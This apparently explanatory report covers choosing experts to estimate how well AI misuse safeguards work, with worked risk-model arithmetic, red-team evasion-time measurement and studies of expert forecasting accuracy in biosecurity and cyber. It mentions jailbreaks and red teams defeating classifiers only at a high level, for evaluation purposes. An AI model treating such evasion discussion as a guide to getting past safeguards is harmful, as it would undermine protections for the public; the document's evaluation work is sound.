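# Choosing experts to estimate how well AI safeguards work: expertise and conflicts of interest

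## Why safeguard estimates depend on the choice of experts

AI safeguards are measures that make it harder to get harmful help from an AI system. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate programs that read a conversation and block it if it looks harmful), and ban users who keep trying. Before a company releases a model that could help someone make a pathogen or write ransomware, it has to judge whether these measures reduce the risk enough. Regulators increasingly ask companies to show how they reached that judgement. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, but does not define these methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what they are.

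### What testing can supply

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary developer deciding whether to release a model protected by a classifier and account bans. The developer will not release the model if the estimated risk with these safeguards exceeds a fixed threshold. To estimate the risk, it first hires a red team, whose members try to defeat the safeguards under agreed rules and earn money when they succeed. The team receives a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each member gets answered and how long that takes. It simulates bans by adding to a red teamer's time the delay a banned user would face in getting a new account, rather than locking anyone out. The developer estimates this delay by having a second red team try to get past the identity checks.

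A company can measure fairly directly how much work it takes to get a dangerous answer out of its model. But risk also depends on facts about people outside the company that it cannot test: how many people a year would try to cause large-scale harm this way, how many weeks they would keep trying before giving up, how often they would succeed without any AI, and how much damage a success would do. Clymer and colleagues leave all of these estimates to "threat model experts" and describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Past incidents give a starting point for some of the numbers, but Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that there is very little data on harm that can be traced to the use of AI. Testing also requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether the test requests resemble what a real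 attacker would ask, and to allow for tricks that a red team cannot legally try.

Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on the untestable numbers. A causal chain is the sequence from a person's decision to attempt harm, through getting help from an AI, to the damage done. Each number or distribution that a risk model needs along the way is a parameter. Suppose there are 1,000 attack attempts a year, of which 4% succeed without AI and 10% succeed with an unguarded model. That makes 40 successful attacks in the first case and 100 in the second. The difference, 60 a year, is the uplift: the additional risk due to an AI system, compared with a world in which it is not available. Now the company switches on its safeguards. The red team's results, together with a guess at how long attackers persist, suggest that only a quarter of attempts still get the help they need. If the other three quarters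 fall back to a 4% success rate, the uplift that remains is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.25 \times (0.10 - 0.04) = 15$$

extra successful attacks a year. If the company's threshold is 10, it can't release the model. But the figure of 1,000 attempts came from experts. Another panel, just as conscientious, might have said 500, and then the same test results give 7.5 and the model goes out. The classifier is no better in the second case than in the first.

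### How an elicitation runs

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements, with their uncertainty, from people with relevant knowledge. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, insist that it should not replace data that could be collected, and that a team should define its decision and build its model before asking experts for numbers.

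Experts could instead estimate the overall risk directly, without a model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts judged how likely AI was to cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths. If current trends continued over the next five years, they gave at least a 10% chance of such harm for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. Even in a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", they put the chance above 5% for all 24. Such estimates can help rank risks, but they are not much use to a company with a particular classifier, because nobody can tell which beliefs about attempts, success rates or damage produced them. The company therefore can't work out what a better classifier would change.

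For separate parameters, Murray and colleagues use a method called the IDEA protocol, which grew out of Australian government work on biosecurity. The letters stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate, though in practice the experts estimate twice. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, lay out the steps in detail. What follows applies them to one parameter from the example: out of 1,000 attempts with an unguarded model, how many would succeed? (The guide recommends asking for a count like this rather than a percentage, since people misread counts less often.)

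Each expert first investigates the question alone. They may read anything and talk to anyone except the other members of the panel. Then they answer privately, in four parts and in this order:

1. the lowest plausible number;
2. the highest plausible number;
3. their best guess;
4. how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the two bounds.

The order matters because people who start with a best guess tend to stay near it. Starting with the extremes makes them think about what could push the number very low or very high. The word "plausible" is meant to stop them from giving bounds so wide that they can't be wrong. For the chance of a single event, such as at least one successful attack next year, the protocol drops the fourth part, since few people can say what it means to be 70% confident in a probability. The benefit of the bounds is less certain than the guide's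 tone suggests. Hanea and colleagues say the idea that bounds improve the best guess, at least for one-off events, is a sensible intuition that hasn't been tested enough.

Say that one expert answers 40, 200, 100 and 60%. Another may have given bounds with 90% confidence, so the two ranges don't mean the same thing. The analyst therefore stretches or shrinks every range to a common level, usually 80%. With best guess $B$, lowest value $L$, highest value $U$, stated confidence $C$ and common level $S$, the new bounds are

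$$B - (B - L)\frac{S}{C} \quad\text{and}\quad B + (U - B)\frac{S}{C}.$$

For this expert, the stretched range runs from 20 to about 233. Experts are asked to name their own confidence level, which is then converted, because earlier experiments had found that this makes people less overconfident. The stretched range is provisional, and experts can change it in the second round if it doesn't reflect their view.

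Next, the experts see each other's answers under code names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of their reasons. Suppose that five experts gave best guesses of 60, 80, 90, 110 and 600, which average 188. The discussion reveals that the fifth expert counted an attempt as a success once the model produced a usable answer, while the other four counted only attempts that ended in damage. The experts don't have to agree. Each answers again in private, so that no one has to back down in front of colleagues or defer to the loudest person. If the second-round guesses are 70, 80, 100, 110 and 140, their average is 100. A figure like "10% succeed" comes from this average. The analyst averages the low and high bounds in the same way and reports the individual answers next to the average.

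Experts do sometimes give wild first answers. Hemming and colleagues describe a group that had to predict how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would find per two-minute tow at one site on the Great Barrier Reef. All but one member said 0.5 or fewer, but the outlier raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The survey found 0.14. Slips like this also occur in work on AI. In the cyber-attack estimates that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes, one expert seems to have overlooked the baseline figure and answered with a third of it.

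The best direct evidence on whether the whole procedure works comes from Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked 76 participants, split at random into eight groups, the starfish question and 13 others about the reef before the real figures were known. By the second round, six of the eight group averages were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess after the discussion, 36 became more accurate, mostly by a modest amount. The study had no control group, so some of that gain may come simply from asking people to think again.

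In the same trial, neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own knowledge predicted who would be accurate. This is strong evidence against relying on one eminent expert, but it doesn't show that the choice of experts hardly matters once there are enough people to average. The reef questions all came from one broad field, and most participants had a background in ecology, whereas a safeguard panel has to cover subjects much further apart. All but one of the reef questions also had an answer within months, while a safeguard panel may never learn how many people would have attempted an attack. If the panel's members share a blind spot, no later survey will reveal it.

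### Who could sit on the panel

Four kinds of expert could estimate how well a safeguard works. A domain specialist is an expert in the field where the harm would occur, here biosecurity or cybersecurity. A red teamer tests a safeguard by trying to defeat it under agreed rules. A safeguard engineer designs, builds or operates the safeguard. A generalist forecaster has a record of accurate probability forecasts across many subjects, and the most accurate are often called superforecasters.

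No single type of expert knows the whole causal chain. A biosecurity specialist may have a good idea of where amateurs go wrong in a laboratory, but not of how long a classifier can withstand a patient user. The reverse is likely true of a red teamer. A panel can therefore easily end up averaging five answers to a question that only one of its members understands. Murray and colleagues looked for people who understood both AI and the field of harm, and found few. A single risk model could take such a person up to a month of part-time work. The shortage is one reason they also tried language models as substitute estimators.

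The people who know a safeguard best also often have a stake in it. The engineer who runs the classifier may have seen which attacks got through last month, which no outsider has. But that engineer also draws a salary from the company, may own shares in it, and has probably spent a year working on the safeguard. These are conflicts of interest, meaning ties or commitments that give an expert a reason to prefer one answer, whether or not they change the answer the expert gives. Averaging the panel's estimates offers little protection, because it cancels only errors that point in different directions. If four of five panel members want the model to ship, the average may be biased in favour of shipping.

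Existing proposals address experts' conflicts of interest unevenly. Hanea and colleagues prefer the analyst and the facilitator to be neutral about the outcome. Clymer and colleagues want a red team that is paid for breaking the safeguard and holds no equity in the company. But for expert estimates that nobody can test, their outline lists only "Expert assessment" as evidence that the numbers are cautious enough, and it sets no condition on who those experts work for. A blanket ban on company staff would be simple to write, but it could exclude the only people who have seen the safeguard fail.

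## Listing the numbers needed and matching each to a kind of expertise

Before choosing experts, a company needs a list of the numbers it wants from them. Clymer and colleagues provide one in the mathematical model behind their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The model's attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

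### The seven inputs

The model needs these numbers and curves:

- $a$, the expected number of attempts a year;
- $T$, the time an attacker is willing to put into an attempt, which differs between attackers and is therefore a distribution;
- $D$, the expected damage from a successful attempt, in deaths or money;
- $p_{\text{none}}(t)$, the chance that an attempt succeeds after time $t$ if there is no AI assistant;
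- $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$, the same chance if the attacker has an unguarded model;
- $Q$, the number of hazardous requests that a novice would put to an unguarded model in a day;
- $E(r)$, the total time it takes to get $r$ requests past the safeguards.

To find the risk without AI, the developer averages the no-AI success curve over the times that attackers are willing to invest, then multiplies by attempts and damage:

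$$R_{\text{none}} = aD \int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt,$$

where $f_T$ describes how common each length of attempt is. The risk with the guarded model has the same form, with a curve $p_{\text{post}}$ in place of $p_{\text{none}}$, and the uplift is the difference between the two risks. (At least one copy of the paper has the unguarded model's curve in the formula for $R_{\text{none}}$. That looks like a misprint, since the paper defines this risk as the risk when nobody has deployed the assistant. With the unguarded curve there, the uplift would come out negative for any safeguard that works.)

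Nobody can observe $p_{\text{post}}$ directly. The developer works it out from the unguarded curve and the red team's results, using the fourth equation in the paper:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

An attacker who has had $r$ requests answered has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but takes longer to get those answers when safeguards are in place. Suppose that a novice would make five requests a day to an unguarded model, and would have a 10% chance of success after 100 requests, on day 20. The red team finds that getting 100 answers past the safeguards takes an extra 30 days, so an attacker who faces them reaches the same 10% on day 50. Repeating this calculation for every number of requests stretches the success curve to the right.

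In this model, a safeguard only delays harmful help, so it prevents harm only if attackers give up before they get it. A 30-day delay would stop most of the extra harm from people who give up after a month, but very little from people who would keep trying for a year. The red team can therefore measure the delay, but someone else has to estimate how much harm it prevents.

Taken literally, the equation also implies that a very strong safeguard can leave attackers worse off than if the AI did not exist, because attackers in the model keep making the same requests in the same order, however long evasion takes. A real attacker would at some point stop using the AI and turn to other sources, such as textbooks. The obvious fix is to use the higher of $p_{\text{post}}$ and $p_{\text{none}}$. The running example already does this by giving attempts that get no AI help a 4% chance of success.

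### Whether one group could know them all

Clymer and colleagues have "threat model experts" estimate six of the seven inputs. The experts rely on their own judgement for $a$, $T$, $D$ and $p_{\text{none}}$. For $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $Q$, they also have the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what the model can do without safeguards. The seventh input, $E(r)$, comes from a red-team evaluation, though the threat model experts choose the requests that the red team works on.

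One person is unlikely to be able to estimate all six numbers. "Threat model expert" is a project role rather than a profession. Estimating $T$ requires some knowledge of how long people stick with a violent or criminal plan. Estimating $p_{\text{none}}$ for a pathogen requires experience of watching beginners fail in a laboratory, and estimating $D$ requires an epidemiologist. The four kinds of expert described earlier don't cover all of this knowledge. A cybersecurity specialist who tracks ransomware gangs may have a rough idea of how many there are and how persistent they are. For pathogens, the nearest equivalent is probably someone who studies terrorism, who may never have worked with microbes or language models.

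Researchers who have built such models have tended to divide the work among people with different expertise. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, four cybersecurity experts with complementary backgrounds helped choose nine attack scenarios, and a reviewer with the relevant specialism then checked the no-AI numbers for each. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* separates what attackers can do from what they are willing to do, and draws on a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and high-performing forecasters.

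A workable division of labour adds three rows to the seven inputs, for account bans, patching and the weakening of a safeguard after release:

| Number | Evidence available | Best-suited expertise | Second opinion | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year, $a$ | Incident reports, arrests and threat intelligence in cyber; very little in biology | Analysts of cybercrime or terrorism | Generalist forecasters | Missing attackers who never get caught |
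| Time invested, $T$ | Histories of past plots and crimes | Analysts of cybercrime or terrorism | Red teamers, who know how tedious evasion is | Picturing only determined attackers |
| Damage per success, $D$ | Victim surveys and insurance claims in cyber; outbreak models in biology | Incident responders and insurers; epidemiologists | Generalist forecasters | Thinking of the famous worst cases |
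| Success without AI, $p_{\text{none}}$ | Penetration tests and breach reports; laboratory experience | Domain specialists with hands-on experience | Specialists who work on defence | Forgetting how much beginners don't know |
| Success with an unguarded model, $p_{\text{pre}}$ | Capability tests; trials comparing people with and without the model | Domain specialists who have used the model | Researchers who ran the tests | Treating a good answer as a completed step |
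| Requests per day, $Q$ | Logs from those trials | Researchers who ran the trials | Domain specialists | Assuming that novices know what to ask |
| Evasion time, $E(r)$ | Red-team timings | Red teamers | Safeguard engineers | Judging novices by their own skill |
| Delay from a ban | Tests of identity checks; records of returning users | Safeguard engineers | Identity-fraud investigators | Seeing only the returning users they catch |
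| Patching speed | Company logs | Safeguard engineers | Red teamers | Taking one blocked example for a blocked method |
| Weakening after release | Continued red teaming; reports of new evasion methods | Safeguard engineers | Red teamers and forecasters | Expecting the next months to resemble the last |

These pairings follow from who has handled the relevant evidence, which does not guarantee that their estimates will be accurate.

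Some rows need more experts than others. The nine cybersecurity experts who estimated AI's effects for the same cyber study disagreed far more about quantities (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, damage) than about the chance of success at each step. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attempts has no upper limit. A wide spread doesn't prove that anyone is badly wrong, but it does mean that replacing one expert with another is likely to change $a$ or $D$ more than it changes a success rate, so it is a bad idea to leave those rows to one person.

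It can also help to split a row. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could draw in new people and let existing attackers work faster. An analyst who knows a lot about recruitment into criminal groups may know little about how quickly those groups can launch another attack. But experts who estimate narrow pieces may each imagine a different attack, and their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert can reasonably estimate a step. They also avoid splitting a step when data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

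The same people should estimate the success rates with and without AI, because uplift depends on the difference between them, which is 10% minus 4% in the running example. If an optimistic specialist estimates one rate and a pessimistic specialist estimates the other, some of the difference will reflect their temperaments. If a panel put the no-AI rate at 7% instead of 4% and kept the other at 10%, the estimated uplift would halve, from 60 successful attacks a year to 30.

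### The numbers in the company's own records

The last three rows of the table describe how the company runs the safeguard day to day, and a red team working for a few weeks sees only part of this.

Suppose that 20 of the 30 days that evasion took in the earlier calculation came from ten account bans, each followed by two days of getting a new account past the identity checks. If banned users can actually return within the hour, evasion takes only about 10 days, and the attacker reaches a 10% chance of success on day 30 instead of day 50. The company can check the second red team's estimate of the delay after a ban against its own records of users who came back, but those records include only the users it recognised.

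Patching speed also affects the calculation, though less visibly. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer despite its safeguards. A red teamer who finds one trick that works on every request could run through the whole list of test requests before the next update. A real novice would have to stop and act on the answers, and might get only a few before the trick stopped working. The developer therefore updates the safeguards during the test after every three answered requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

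The figure of three answers a day comes from experts, who judge that a novice couldn't benefit from more. It isn't among the seven inputs, so a company that recruited experts only for those inputs could easily overlook it. If real attackers could benefit from ten answers a day, the test would make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

Safeguards can also weaken after release. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, its summary of the same paper, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects new methods of evasion to emerge and more people to try them. Clymer and colleagues do not estimate how fast this happens. They have the red team continue its work after release, and they simulate the worst case, in which someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard at once. With their illustrative inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because an attack takes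 a novice a long time. The developer allows itself one month to respond, a figure they call arbitrary. They add that a month would be too slow if an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days. Whether the response time is safe therefore depends partly on $T$ and the success curves, which safeguard engineers are not well placed to judge. The engineers can contribute a record of how many jailbreaks surfaced each month and how long each one kept working.

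Outsiders will struggle to get these figures. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to translate several companies' definitions of a dangerous model into a common measure of expected harm. They conclude that verifying a company's claims about restricted access requires audit access to data on its identity checks, monitoring failures, resistance to jailbreaks and hijacked user accounts. They warn that some of these measurements may not exist publicly.

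Even inside the company, no single person is likely to have all the data. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a team that combines enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, among other fields. An engineer who trains a classifier may not know how many banned users return, so a request for "someone from safeguards" could easily bring in the wrong person.

The same company teams may also know something about $a$, since they see people trying to misuse the model. They don't see people who use a competitor's model or no model, and they rarely learn whether a blocked user went on to attack anyone. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues) recommends that AI companies and threat-intelligence teams build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. Outside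 analysts could then estimate attempts without relying on the company's interpretation of its logs.

### Incident records in cyber, hypothetical attacks in biology

Cybersecurity specialists can start from catalogues of known software flaws, reports on past breaches, and the results of penetration tests, in which hired testers break into real systems with permission. Researchers can also let a model attack a mock network. Anterola and colleagues cite a 32-step attack on a simulated company. No model from before 2026 completed all the steps, but in a test that year, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 runs. A specialist still has to judge how much harder the attack would be against defenders who are actively responding, but this takes less guesswork than making an estimate with no data.

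Murray and colleagues found some evidence that cybersecurity specialists can recognise a bad number. They asked one specialist to check twelve probabilities, three of which they had replaced with false figures and false reasons to match. He objected to all three. One reviewer and three planted errors don't prove much, but the test only makes sense in a field where reviewers can compare the figures with real attacks.

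Even in cyber, where records exist, experts may disagree widely about damage. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90% interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024 came to 16.6 billion dollars. The two figures measure different things, since the estimate covers the whole world and includes spending on defence. Still, an expert who starts from police reports and one who starts from global surveys could differ thirtyfold on damage before considering AI.

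Biology has almost no attack data to start from. Anterola and colleagues put the rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, so experts have to estimate how often a hypothetical novice would fail at a given stage. No later data will correct these estimates unless attacks start to happen. Anterola and colleagues call this a difference of kind from cyber, where they believe observed frequencies can correct a wrong estimate. Their own cyber figures weaken the contrast a little, because they chose the baseline values for individual types of attack so that the total would match the 500 billion. But a cyber analyst who doubts one of those values can at least look for better data.

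Tests of AI models fill only part of the gap in biology. In trials that Anthropic ran, people with help from its Claude Opus 4.5 model scored 1.97 times as high on written laboratory protocols as people without it, but Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals. A better protocol may still not lead to a successful attack, because much of the difficulty lies in physical work and in skills people learn by doing. A domain specialist has to judge how much of the improvement in written protocols would carry over to laboratory work.

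For these reasons Anterola and colleagues argue that a panel on biological risk must contain more than biosecurity experts. They ask for three groups:

- biosecurity experts who can translate test scores into real-world uplift;
- biological-weapons experts who can judge whether a threat scenario is realistic;
- biodefence practitioners who know how well the barriers at each stage are likely to hold.

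They also think training experts to give calibrated estimates and drawing out their disagreements in a structured way matter more in biology than in cyber, because biology has no attack database for them to consult.

Some of the disagreement will be about the model's structure. If an attacker must succeed at every stage, the developer multiplies the chances of success together, so one very difficult stage keeps the total low. But some stages may offer several routes. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. A specialist who has considered only one route would answer 10%. Anterola and colleagues leave open how far such alternatives exist at the acquisition and delivery stages, and want a wider panel to settle it.

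Anterola and colleagues' panel would suit the two success curves but would not be enough to judge a safeguard. The biology part of their analysis gives no values for the number of attempts or the damage per attack, and their three groups include nobody whose job is to defeat or operate an AI safeguard. A company that recruited only these people would have good advice on the 4% and the 10% in the running example, but would need other experts for the 1,000 attempts and the share of attackers who get past the classifier.

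### Where the choice of expert matters most

The running example reduces the model to four numbers. The number of attempts and the two success rates give the uplift without safeguards, 60 successful attacks a year. The fourth number, the access share, is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the AI help they need despite the safeguards. It replaces $E(r)$, $Q$ and $T$, because an attacker gets that help if they are willing to spend as much time as evasion takes. If the access share is $s$, the residual uplift, which is the uplift that remains with the safeguards in place, is $60s$, and the safeguards remove $60(1-s)$.

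Suppose that three experts study the same red-team results and draw different conclusions about how patient real attackers are:

| Access share | Residual uplift (successes a year) | Uplift removed (successes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 57 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 48 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 36 |

The company's release decision depends on how many extra attacks will still happen with the safeguard in place, and the experts' estimates of that number run from 3 to 24, a factor of eight. If the company instead asks how many attacks the safeguard prevents, the experts seem to agree fairly well, because their answers run from 36 to 57, a factor of about 1.6. With a threshold of 10 extra attacks, the company can release the model based on the first expert's estimate but not on either of the other two. Extra attacks reach that threshold when the access share is one sixth.

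The mismatch grows as safeguards improve. If one expert estimates the access share at 1% and another at 5%, their estimates of the harm prevented differ by only 4%, but their estimates of the remaining harm differ fivefold. So a company with a very good safeguard has more reason to worry about who estimates the access share, even if everyone on the panel agrees that the safeguard is very good.

By contrast, if one expert estimates 500 attempts and another 2,000, the resulting estimates of harm prevented and harm remaining both differ fourfold. A company that wants to know whether a safeguard is worth its cost should therefore focus on recruiting experts to estimate attempts, damage and the success rates. If it has to show that the remaining risk is below a threshold, it needs equally good experts to estimate the access share.

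The cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues has the same weak point. Under their central assumptions, public access to one of the most capable models of early 2026 adds about $68 billion of harm a year. To stay below a benchmark of $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an openly available service allows. They chose these values as illustrations, and they say their evidence is weakest on how well access restrictions work, even though the verdict on a restricted release depends on it.

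The running example leaves out two things that an expert might ask about, and the first is partial help. In the example, an attempt gets either full help from the AI or none, while in Clymer and colleagues' model the chance of success rises gradually as the answers accumulate. Suppose 40% of attempts get half the benefit, and so succeed 7% of the time. The residual uplift is then 12, the same as if 20% of attempts had got full help. One expert might reasonably report an access share of 0.4 and another 0.2, so whoever writes the question has to specify how to count partial help.

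The example also holds the number of attempts fixed, as Clymer and colleagues do. A reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the LessWrong forum, objected to this kind of calculation because attacks may multiply once they become profitable, while victims who lose enough money will improve their defences. Suppose that an unguarded model raised attempts from 1,000 to 1,500. Successes would rise from 40 to 150 a year, an uplift of 110 rather than 60. Entering 1,500 throughout the original formula would understate the uplift at 90, because it also raises the number of attacks assumed to happen without AI. The panel should therefore estimate the number of attempts both with and without the model.

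## What each kind of expert judges well and badly

The table in the previous section matched each number to the people who have handled the relevant evidence, but those people may not give accurate answers. Researchers have tested the accuracy of biologists and generalist forecasters several times. The accuracy of red teamers and safeguard engineers depends a lot on how soon they find out that they were wrong.

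### Where accuracy could come from

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, examine when a safety analyst has good reason to believe an expert's estimate of a rare accident. They note that "expert" can mean someone with qualifications and experience or someone whose forecasts come true. A risk estimate needs the second kind, but a company recruiting a panel can usually see only people's qualifications.

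Three advantages could make one person's forecasts better than another's:

- private information, such as logs that a safeguard engineer can read and an outsider can't;
- an understanding of causes, which lets a civil engineer work out whether a new structure will stand;
- general skill at forecasting, which superforecasters appear to have.

Private information and forecasting skill help most when the past is a good guide to the future. Understanding causes can help in new situations too. But none of these helps much when data are scarce and nobody understands the causes well, which is roughly the situation for anyone estimating how many people will attempt a biological attack next year.

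People also need feedback to get better at estimating. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of weather forecasters, who see within days whether they were right. A red teamer learns within hours whether an attempt got past the safeguards. A biosecurity specialist who puts the chance of a catastrophic epidemic at 0.3% a year may never find out whether that was a good estimate. Suppose a colleague says 1.5%. The specialist gives a year without such an epidemic a 99.7% chance and the colleague gives it 98.5%, so they learn almost nothing from one such year about who is right. The record would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1 only after about 250 years in a row without an epidemic of that kind.

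Experience without feedback can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Rae and Alexander cite research in which experts gave narrower ranges than lay people but were no closer to the truth. Even insurance underwriters did only slightly better than lay people on questions about death rates that they dealt with in their work.

Rae and Alexander conclude that expert estimates are not fit to measure risk as an objective quantity. They suggest that experts might do better to describe a risk and its uncertainties than to put a number on it. A company deciding whether to release a model can't fully follow that advice, because releasing it means the company has in effect judged the remaining risk to be low enough, even if no one wrote down a number. The criticism is hard to answer for estimates of the number of attempts or the damage from a successful biological attack. It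 has much less force for estimates of evasion time, or of how often beginners complete a laboratory task, because people can check those against test results.

One of their examples applies quite directly to safeguards. Engineering standards for safety-critical systems set target failure rates so low that nobody could demonstrate them. An expert who says a system meets such a target is in practice endorsing its design. Similarly, a specialist who says 1% of attackers will get past a classifier may mean little more than that it looks well built.

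### Seniority and reputation

When feedback is scarce, a company may choose experts by reputation. Burgman and colleagues tested this approach on 123 specialists in medicine, epidemiology, ecology and related fields, who attended six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010. After short introductions, the participants privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions about the workshop's subject. They then answered between five and ten factual questions, which the organisers had drawn from unpublished experiments, regulatory databases and similar sources. They used the four-part format described earlier, and most participants discussed their answers, then answered again in private.

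The participants agreed closely on who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with the ratings others gave them, and people with more years of experience tended to get higher ratings in all six workshops. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. In the second round, the correlation between reputation and accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.47 and was not statistically significant in any workshop.

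Reputation may still be weakly linked to accuracy. The groups had only 13 to 25 members, too few to detect a weak link, and better-regarded participants tended to be more accurate in the second round in five of the six workshops, though only barely in one of them. A rough pooling of the six results gives a correlation of about 0.18. Reputation would then account for about 3% of the differences in accuracy, so a company would gain very little by choosing experts by reputation.

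The group average usually did at least as well as the best-regarded member. This comparison may favor the group, because it seems to use the group's answers from after the discussion but that member's answers from before it. Senior people also benefited from the discussion. In a workshop on frog biology, the better-regarded participants did slightly worse than the rest at first but better by the second round, mainly because several of the most experienced people improved a lot after clarifying the questions and hearing other views. A specialist's first answer may therefore poorly reflect what they know.

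Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them. Only one of their 124 participants refused to share their estimates, so experts may mind being tested less than organisers fear. It is less clear what a test should contain. Rae and Alexander describe a 25-year dispute over the Classical Method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Its critics say that scores on these questions mostly reflect skill at expressing uncertainty. A person who knows little about the subject but is well calibrated, meaning that their 80% ranges contain the truth about 80% of the time, could therefore outrank a specialist. Roger Cooke, who defends the method, replies that the weights are meant to favour well-calibrated experts, and that calibration on the test questions should carry over to the real ones.

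The dispute matters less if the test closely resembles the job. For example, a company could ask its biologists to predict the result of a laboratory trial before that result is released.

### Domain specialists

A biosecurity specialist with laboratory experience has watched experiments fail and often knows why. A cybersecurity specialist may have investigated breaches or broken into systems with permission. Few specialists of either kind have watched a novice try to use an AI system for an attack, so they have to guess how much difference the system would make. They also have to guess how many people would try.

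The most direct evidence on how specialists judge AI safeguards comes from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. The specialists included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering-biology consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Twenty-seven of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The generalists had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

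Everyone estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI systems had reached some level of ability by early 2026. In a further set of questions, they assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus, and estimated how far protective measures would bring the risk down. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians in its memo on the study:

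| Scenario | Median specialist's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The memo describes the superforecasters' results for the baseline and capability scenarios as similar to the specialists', and both groups thought that the protective measures could remove most of the added risk. The median estimate was slightly lower for the scenario in which half of all non-experts could actually make a virus than for the one with a high score on a test, although the first seems more dangerous. This suggests that differences of a quarter of a percentage point mean little.

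Nobody can check the epidemic estimates yet, and one year's outcome will be weak evidence of their accuracy. The panel's predictions about AI were easier to check, and at least one was badly wrong. Most participants thought no AI system would match the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the team by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI systems had probably also reached a second threshold, for long written answers to questions about biological threats.

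Averaging the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates would not have helped, because both groups made the same mistake. The mistake also meant that the specialists' baseline estimate of 0.3% annual risk was too low by their own reasoning, which put the risk at 1.5% with an AI system that good at the test. A company should therefore show its panel current test results instead of asking it to guess what the model can do.

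The safeguard estimate is of limited use to a company. Going from 1.25% to 0.4% removes about 90% of what AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). But the 0.4% assumes that developers keep their models' weights private and add protections against jailbreaks, and that the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The 90% therefore can't be credited to the AI safeguards alone. The participants were also not judging a particular classifier with red-team results in front of them, so the study provides little evidence of how well specialists would estimate the access share for a real product.

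A later study tested specialists on a number much closer to the success rates in the running example. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from summer 2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

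| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

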